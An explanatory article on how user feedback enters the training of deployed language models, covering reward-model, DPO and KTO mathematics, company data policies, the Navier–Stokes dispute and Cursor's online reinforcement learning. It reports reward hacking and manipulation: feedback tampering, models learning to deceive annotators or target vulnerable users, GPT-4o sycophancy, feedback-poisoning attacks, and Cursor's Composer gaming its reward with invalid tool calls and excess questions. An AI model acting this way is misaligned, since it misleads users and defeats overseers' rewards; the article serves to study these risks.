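# Training deployed AI models on user feedback: risks and ways to contain them

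## How user feedback reaches a deployed model's training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that offer these models as chatbots or coding assistants collect user feedback, which is any signal from people using the deployed model, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or a programmer's decision to keep an edit. Some companies then train the next version on that feedback. Users bring real problems and often know whether an answer helped, so their feedback can make the model better at its work. But all users normally share one set of weights, so feedback from some of them, including vulnerable and hostile users, can change the answers everyone else gets.

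People hold roughly three views on whether models should learn from user feedback. Some would keep it entirely out of the training signal, which is any information that determines how the weights change. Others want models to learn from users directly. A third group, in between, would allow feedback only after checks that users do not control. All three views concern particular steps in a process that most users never see.

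### From a click to a new model

When a user clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's help with a cover letter, the company first logs the vote, usually with far more than the rated response. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?* (December 2025).

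Engineers then filter the data, leaving out conversations that users' settings exclude and trying to remove personal details. Meta also discards duplicates and low-quality content.

The remaining conversations need labels, which are verdicts in a form that training software can use. The user's vote can serve as the label, or a human reviewer can supply one. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explained in August 2026 that reviewers read a subset of chats with its assistant Gemini, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later models. A model trained this way learns to imitate the reviewer's answer to the user's question.

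OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training stage in unusual detail. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates each response, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, one of the signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The effect of a single thumbs-up therefore depends on how many other votes there are and how heavily the company counts votes as a whole.

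Before a new version reaches users, it has to pass a set of tests called a release gate. In 2025 OpenAI's consisted of automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations that could block a launch and, finally, an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with everyone else's. A company that never trained on users' votes could therefore still use them to choose which of two candidate models to ship. Each such choice carries much less information than a million labelled responses, but over many releases these choices would favour the same qualities as training on votes would.

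### Kinds of feedback and the people who give it

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user means to give, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two responses or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the company infers a judgment, such as a follow-up question, an accepted edit or a return visit the next day. Implicit signals are plentiful because every user produces them, but they are harder to interpret. Someone who leaves a chat after one answer may have solved the problem or given up on it. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an intermediate case, in which the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and the one users select for their own purposes becomes training data.

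Much of the human feedback used to train language models comes from paid annotators, and Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A company buying this data agrees on detailed instructions with a vendor, then receives weekly batches for perhaps six weeks. It expects to throw out much of the early batches. A small contract may cost around $500,000. Annotators often compare two responses on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Engineers commonly reduce these ratings to "A beats B" before training.

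End users receive no instructions for rating responses, and the company cannot retrain or dismiss them. But they have a real stake in the answer, and they judge the output of the model the company wants to improve. The latter is useful because, as Lambert notes, preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. A drawback is that the user who rates a response also wrote the prompt. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should do both, given the risk of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests). An annotation project can assign the two jobs to different people, which is not possible with a thumbs button.

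### Reward models

A vote changes nothing until some rule turns it into an adjustment of the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the link is a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict how people would rate a response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard version. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response, and let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$, with its own weights $\phi$, gives each response a score, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

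$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts $\phi$ until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The task is simpler with thumbs data, because the network can estimate how likely a response is to get a thumbs-up.

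Reinforcement learning then looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a copy from before this stage of training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from that copy's. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text unlike anything the raters judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

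Because the reward model can score any response, the preferences of the people who vote also influence answers to prompts that no voter wrote. The people who receive those answers may never have voted.

### Learning from pairs: DPO

RLHF is cumbersome, since it needs an extra network and a reinforcement-learning loop that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, which means training a model to make preferred responses likelier and rejected ones less likely. They began from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is

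$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up where the reward is high. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the results sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in terms of the language model alone:

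$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded comparisons, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. This log ratio measures how much more likely the model is to give a response than the reference model, and is negative if the model is less likely to give it. The loss falls as the preferred response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

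$Z(x)$ cancels only when there are two responses to the same prompt. A chatbot user normally sees one response and may or may not vote on it, so an ordinary thumbs-up has no second response to compare against. A company can occasionally show two answers side by side, as ChatGPT has done.

### Learning from single votes: KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for a partner. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

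$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now contains single responses, each with one vote. As in DPO, $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ is the log ratio. The value $v$ is how good the outcome is from a human point of view, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $v$ levels off. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable examples. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies, and is included only to keep the loss nonnegative.

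The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls only if the model has become more likely to give that response by more than this drift. A crude change that raises $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ together does not lower the loss, so the model has to learn what was specifically good about the response. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log ratios and replacing a negative average with zero.

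Thumbs data suits KTO mainly because one response with one vote is a complete training example. Such data is also cheaper and more abundant than comparisons. KTO can also handle lopsided votes. If thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up ten to one, the recommended weights are $\lambda_U = 1$ for thumbs-down and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 for thumbs-up. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples for one model, Llama-7B, and adjusted the weights in this way, KTO still outperformed DPO. In another test they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72% and left no pairs. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model beat a set of reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly four points either way, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods performed about equally well.

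KTO also gives very little weight to examples to which the model already assigns extremely high or low probability. That offers some protection against misclicks, though Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it can also keep the model from learning from difficult but necessary examples.

These experiments used research datasets, mostly comparisons that the researchers had split into good and bad halves, and no votes from a live product. They show that single verdicts are a workable format, but not whether customers' verdicts are as informative as those in a research dataset. Lambert lists KTO among the approaches that researchers have explored in less detail than comparisons.

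### How fast the weights change

Feedback reaches a frozen model most slowly, because its weights stay the same until the company releases a new version. Periodic retraining produces a series of frozen models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training and a new round of tests. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has reported a loop of about five hours from user feedback to an updated model. Feedback takes effect fastest when a model learns during use, because its weights change as people work with it, without a separate release. A faster loop allows mistakes to be corrected sooner but leaves less time to examine the feedback or test the result.

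The pace of data collection is a poor guide to where a system falls on this scale. Meta adds new data, including people's interactions with its AI features, on a rolling basis, but it could still change the weights quite infrequently.

Some lasting changes do not involve the model's weights. A product can save text, called memory, and later put it back into the context, which is the text the model has before it during a conversation. If a user tells an assistant to stop using bullet points and it stores that preference, the effect is normally limited to that user's account, whereas new weights reach everyone who gets the new version. Continual learning, meaning lasting change in a deployed system as a result of its use, includes both stored memory and new weights, but their risks are very different in scale.

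The division has exceptions. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions the company places in the context, can affect all users at once, and OpenAI edited it as a first remedy for the GPT-4o update. A conversation that adds to one user's memory may also enter a training set later, unless the user's settings prevent it.

### What the companies allow themselves to use

OpenAI and Google train on conversations from ordinary consumer accounts by default. OpenAI has data sharing switched on for personal Free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to its page *What if I want to keep my history on* (as of June 2026). Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which the privacy site anoni.net found on by default for adults when it checked Google's pages on 8 November 2026 (*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*,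 2026).

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented it as a choice, which new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* suggests that the opt-out rule remains in the policy dated 10 September 2026.

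At all three companies, a rating can override the opt-out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that OpenAI may train on the whole conversation if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. The version dated 13 March 2026 did not include that statement. Anthropic makes the same exception for material that users report through its feedback tools. If a user gives feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects it together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them, has trained staff review it, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technology. Google's temporary chats do not accept feedback.

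Meta's terms are harder to compare. Its transparency page, undated but online in March 2026, lists interactions with its AI features among its training data and mentions human ratings as one possible kind of label. According to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), Facebook's privacy policy covers feedback given to the AI as well as prompts and responses. In a March 2026 addition to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta said it may train on private messages that people choose to share with its AI features. Consent rules vary by country, and Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) notes that people in the EU can object.

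AI developers mostly do not train on business customers' data. OpenAI does not do so unless they opt in, Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to them, and Google needs permission from organisations on qualifying Workspace plans. The feedback available for training therefore comes disproportionately from private individuals.

These policies grant permission but don't describe what companies actually do. "May use to train" could mean that a vote becomes a reward, that a reviewer rewrites the answer, or that the conversation helps train a filter for harmful content. OpenAI was more specific in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to behave, but gave no figure for how much those signals count.

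## The case for keeping users out of the training signal

Isolation means that nothing an end user does can affect the training signal, so no vote, edit or conversation would become a reward, a label or an example for the model to imitate. The company's own staff or paid annotators would judge responses instead, perhaps with help from AI judges (language models that score other models' output). The case for isolation is based on worries about manipulation, security and confidentiality. The theory about manipulation is the most developed, and some of it is older than ChatGPT.

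### Why approval rewards influence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a system receives from the reward its designers intended. When people's feedback shapes the reward, a system can earn more reward by doing the task better or by influencing the feedback, which is called feedback tampering. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a reward model, while Everitt and colleagues also include a system avoiding correction.

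In their example, a program pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the program walks past the user, the user corrects the function so that each diamond adds a point and each rock subtracts one. The grid also contains squares that hold the reward settings, and stepping on one flips the sign of that setting. The program scores highest by setting both rocks and diamonds to plus one and pushing everything into the goal area, including the rocks the designers didn't want.

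Everitt and colleagues analyze incentives with diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. However capable a system becomes, it can have an incentive to influence people's feedback only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that feedback, to its reward. This is the best theoretical argument for isolation, which removes the chain running through the end user. A filter on feedback leaves that chain in place and has to keep working as models improve.

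The analysis covers systems that learn during deployment. Everitt and colleagues expect much of it to apply to training in separate rounds, which is closer to how most chatbots are updated, but they do not work out the details. The problem can arise without the model planning anything. If users happen to give more thumbs-up to comforting falsehoods than to unwelcome facts, training makes the model more likely to produce the falsehoods.

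Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raise a similar concern on statistical grounds in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a source the learner cannot affect. A news recommender breaks this assumption, because the articles it shows today affect who comes back tomorrow and what they want to read. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. It can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision warning prevents collisions. It becomes a problem when a recommender that is supposed to predict people's clicks improves its score by making people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues note that the same thing can happen whenever training uses human feedback, since a model can score better by making people easier to satisfy.

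Krueger and colleagues also tested when learners act on an incentive to make their future predictions easier. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that averaged zero. Zero was the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to give up accuracy on the current prediction to make later ones easier, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection raised accuracy but made readers' interests drift faster and further. The simulation assumed that articles change readers, so it cannot show how strong the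 effect is in real life.

Choosing which candidate model to ship based on users' ratings is a similar kind of selection. Krueger and colleagues did not study that practice, but if the resemblance holds, full isolation would also have to keep those ratings out of release decisions.

### A user who changes during the conversation

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the changing person into the mathematics. Let $u_t$ be the user's state at step $t$, meaning the beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect how the user judges an answer. Let $s_t$ be the rest of the situation and $a_t$ the model's action. What happens next depends on all three:

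$$(s_{t+1},\,u_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\,u_t,\,a_t).$$

Each state of the user has its own reward function, $R_u$, which is why Carroll and colleagues call reward functions influenceable. A system trained on ratings as they come in looks for the policy $\pi$, or way of choosing actions, that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{u_t}(s_t,\,a_t,\,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps that count. The action $a_t$ affects the total twice. It earns a rating now, and through $T$ it helps determine what sort of person gives the next one.

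The paper's example is Bob, who at first hates being shown conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points but turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100. After two steps the total is zero, and from the third step onwards the system gains points overall by converting Bob.

With other numbers, two steps are enough. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan that has a serious flaw, then asks for a one-page summary of the plan. The reward for each reply is the chance of a thumbs-up, and the summary is identical in both cases. These figures are invented:

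| First reply | Reward for first reply | Reward for summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Calls the plan sound | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

This user is slightly wary of praise, so honesty does better on the first reply, but misleading the user does better over both replies. The whole advantage comes from the summary, because a user who believes in the plan enjoys reading about it more than one who has just learned it will fail.

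Rewarding each reply separately would only partly fix this. Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon (a smaller $H$) removes some incentives to influence people and leaves others. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead ignores the lost trust. A chatbot's user also votes after the answer has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to an objective that evaluates everything from the person's final state. That objective rewards converting Bob even if there is only one step.

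They examined eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One objective accepts only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

Isolation most resembles the option in which designers pick one standard of judgment and apply it throughout. The company counts its annotators' judgment and ignores the user's later satisfaction, so the system isn't rewarded for winning over a particular user. But Carroll and colleagues point out that someone has to make a moral choice about whose standard to use, and that a system can still change people while meeting that standard.

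### A privilege that ordinary software withholds

Most software lets users change their own records and little else. Someone with a free account on a photo-sharing site can delete their pictures but cannot edit the program that runs for everyone. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their task requires. A model's weights determine its behavior much as code determines a program's, so training the weights on user votes gives anyone who can open an account a small influence over how the model behaves for everyone.

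The user who rates a response also writes the prompt, and can therefore choose which of the model's behaviors to influence. An attacker could repeatedly ask which software library to use for some task, clicking thumbs-up whenever the model recommends a library the attacker controls and thumbs-down otherwise. Each click would look like an ordinary customer's opinion. This is feedback poisoning, which means giving deliberately misleading feedback to change what a model learns. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the reasons to expect imperfect feedback from users.

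Open-source projects accept code from strangers too, but a maintainer can read each change before accepting it and remove it later. Nobody can read a change to billions of weights that way. To remove one user's influence with certainty, a company would have to retrain from an earlier version of the model without that user's data.

The comparison with code does overstate the effect of a single vote, since one click among millions may make no detectable difference. Some ordinary software also lets strangers affect a shared system. Spam filters learn from the messages people report, and search rankings respond to what people publish and link to. Those services are useful, but their operators constantly have to counter people who game them. Poisoning experiments can measure how many hostile accounts it takes to change a language model today, but a company that trains on votes would have to keep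 stopping attackers as they adapt. Keeping users' votes out of training would avoid that problem.

### Conversations that might resurface

Training on a conversation can carry its contents into a model that other people use. If a user gives a thumbs-up to code that contains their password, preference tuning makes the model more likely to repeat that code, including the password. A reward model trained on the same vote learns only to score responses, so it could expose the password only indirectly. Companies try to remove personal details before training, but a trade secret or an unpublished idea may contain nothing that a privacy filter would recognise.

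In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) asks whether a model trained on user conversations could give a stranger a key that someone accidentally included in a coding session. He also asks whether a competitor could learn a company's plans by asking the model what the company will do next. Someone at OpenAI once assured Willison that the company takes great pains to prevent such "regurgitation", but would not describe how.

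Willison was writing about a dispute that began in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout that time. They thought their prompts were private, according to Scientific American.

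On 15 August the pair obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI started its own project on 1 September after hearing rumours that it later connected to the pair, and had its proof about 88 hours after launching the first AI agents. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff on 6 September whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He said they replied that the model did not look up user data, and that they did not answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

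OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out" this. It added that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result involves no outside force, whereas theirs does.

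The next day OpenAI went further in a statement to the New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, which is a separate matter from training on them.

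Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster had a business or a personal account, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on the drafts. Another possible explanation involves no user data. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

So the episode is weak evidence that a private conversation resurfaced, but better evidence that a company that trains on conversations can find it hard to rule out their influence afterwards. De-identification removes the author's name but leaves the idea, which in mathematics may be the only thing worth protecting. If OpenAI had kept all user conversations out of training, it could have answered Buckmaster's question with "no". Individuals who opt out get some of the same protection, as long as they never click a rating button.

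### Annotators and AI judges are gameable too

One objection to excluding users is that somebody still has to rate the responses. Carroll and colleagues warn that RLHF can teach a model to win over paid annotators by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions, and conclude that models can game any form of feedback at least somewhat. AI judges do not solve the problem either, since models in Williams and colleagues' experiments sometimes learned subtler manipulation when a judge filtered the training data.

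Defenders of isolation can answer that a model usually has much less information about an annotator than about its user. People tell chatbots about their jobs, marriages and health, and a product with memory may keep some of it. Annotators often read conversations that someone else wrote, which contain no clues about the annotator, so the model is limited to tricks that work on raters in general. With users it can be more selective. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to recognise the few users who were open to manipulation and behaved well with the rest.

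An annotator also has less at stake than a user. Someone paid to compare two answers about whether to quit a job is not hoping to hear that quitting is a good idea. Annotators also seldom return to a conversation in the state of mind the last answer put them in, so training on their ratings rewards the model less for changing how they think.

This answer is plausible, but it rests on how annotation work is usually organised. An experiment that trained the same model on both groups' feedback would be more convincing. The answer also fails where annotators and users share a weakness. If neither can find the bug in a long program, a confident explanation will fool both. Keeping users out of the training signal helps here only if the company gives its annotators the time and tools to check.

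The answer is even weaker for AI judges. One judge may score every response in a training run, and it has the same blind spots each time. The model can discover them by trial and error, without prior information about the judge.

### How far the researchers themselves go

None of the researchers who make the manipulation argument calls for full isolation in these papers. Williams and colleagues present their results as a warning about using gameable feedback as a target for reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues ask developers to weigh the risks of influence against the loss of useful abilities, and point out that influencing people is the main purpose of a tutoring or therapy chatbot. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between environments so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

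The nearest thing to isolation in commercial use is the default for business customers, whose data AI developers mostly leave out of training.

Everitt and colleagues want to redesign the learning system so that it has no reason to tamper with feedback. One of their proposals is to prevent the system's actions from changing what it should expect to learn about the intended reward. Their approach keeps the user involved. In their grid example, the user is the one who knows that the task is to collect diamonds, so a program cut off from the user would go on collecting rocks unless somebody else noticed the mistake.

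## The case for learning directly from users

People who want models to learn directly from users think much real work resembles Everitt and colleagues' grid example, in which only the user knew the goal. A stranger can check whether an email is polite, but the sender knows much better whether it will suit the recipient.

### What annotators and simulated users miss

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators' ratings reflect their own opinions and rules of thumb and miss how a person's needs change during a task. It also argues that the number of ratings grows with the labelling budget rather than with use of the product.

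Users give a lot of feedback without being asked. Jin and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access. They used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. About 27% were retries of an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. So user feedback is typically a short correction, which carries much more information than a thumbs-down.

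Real requests are also more varied than the prompts in annotated datasets, though the difference can be small. WildChat scored 0.865 on a measure of how much requests differ from one another, while two widely used annotated datasets scored 0.751 and 0.848.

A company can avoid using both annotators and real users by having a language model play the user. This is cheap and repeatable, but the imitation is imperfect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, all helped by the same AI agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

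The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Both studies looked at testing, but the problem probably applies to training too, because a model trained with agreeable simulated users gets little practice with people who are vague or annoyed.

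### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the prominent reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that a model trained on human judgments cannot get far beyond them. For example, an expert who rates a health assistant's advice normally does so before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. If the expert underrates an unfamiliar strategy, the model will not learn it.

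They would rather use grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. Someone who has baked a cake can report whether it was tasty, and such reports should eventually lead to better recipes than an expert's opinion would. As an example of learning from experience, they cite AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had developed over many years, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system.

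Users would choose the goals the model learns to pursue. If someone asks an assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network could compute a reward from their heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and those reports would adjust how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning.

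Silver and Sutton think this could make AI safer in some ways. A system that keeps learning could detect that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage. They admit that neither is guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

Silver and Sutton's argument supports training on consequences better than it supports training on votes. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up on a recipe usually hasn't baked the cake yet, so the click is a prejudgement, just as a paid expert's rating would be, and the user may know less about baking than the expert. AlphaProof needed no users. Where their proposal does involve users, user satisfaction becomes the system's ultimate goal, which recreates the incentive to influence feedback that Everitt and colleagues described. Silver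 and Sutton compare correcting a reward to the way people adjust goals when they see others gaming the system, but such a correction works only if someone notices the gaming.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, has published the most detailed account of a commercial product that learns this way. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

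Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, $p$, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

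which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model trained on this reward should learn to show nothing when its chances are worse than that. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. Annotators probably could not have taught the model when to make suggestions, because whether a suggestion is welcome at a particular keystroke depends on what the programmer is about to do.

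### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, which have worked very well. Their reason for adding real use is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. One round of the loop goes as follows:

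1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to users through the editor's Auto setting.
2. The editor records how people respond, and Cursor's software condenses billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
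5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting data on it.

This takes about five hours. The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model it is adjusting. Data from an older checkpoint makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

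Cursor used A/B tests to measure the improvement in Composer 1.5. The model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them without margins of error. The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code improved in other ways. Still, a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had to work with it, so persistence is a more reliable sign of quality than a click.

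### Do real users expose cheating?

The loop also taught Composer two ways of reward hacking, or getting reward without doing the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

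In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

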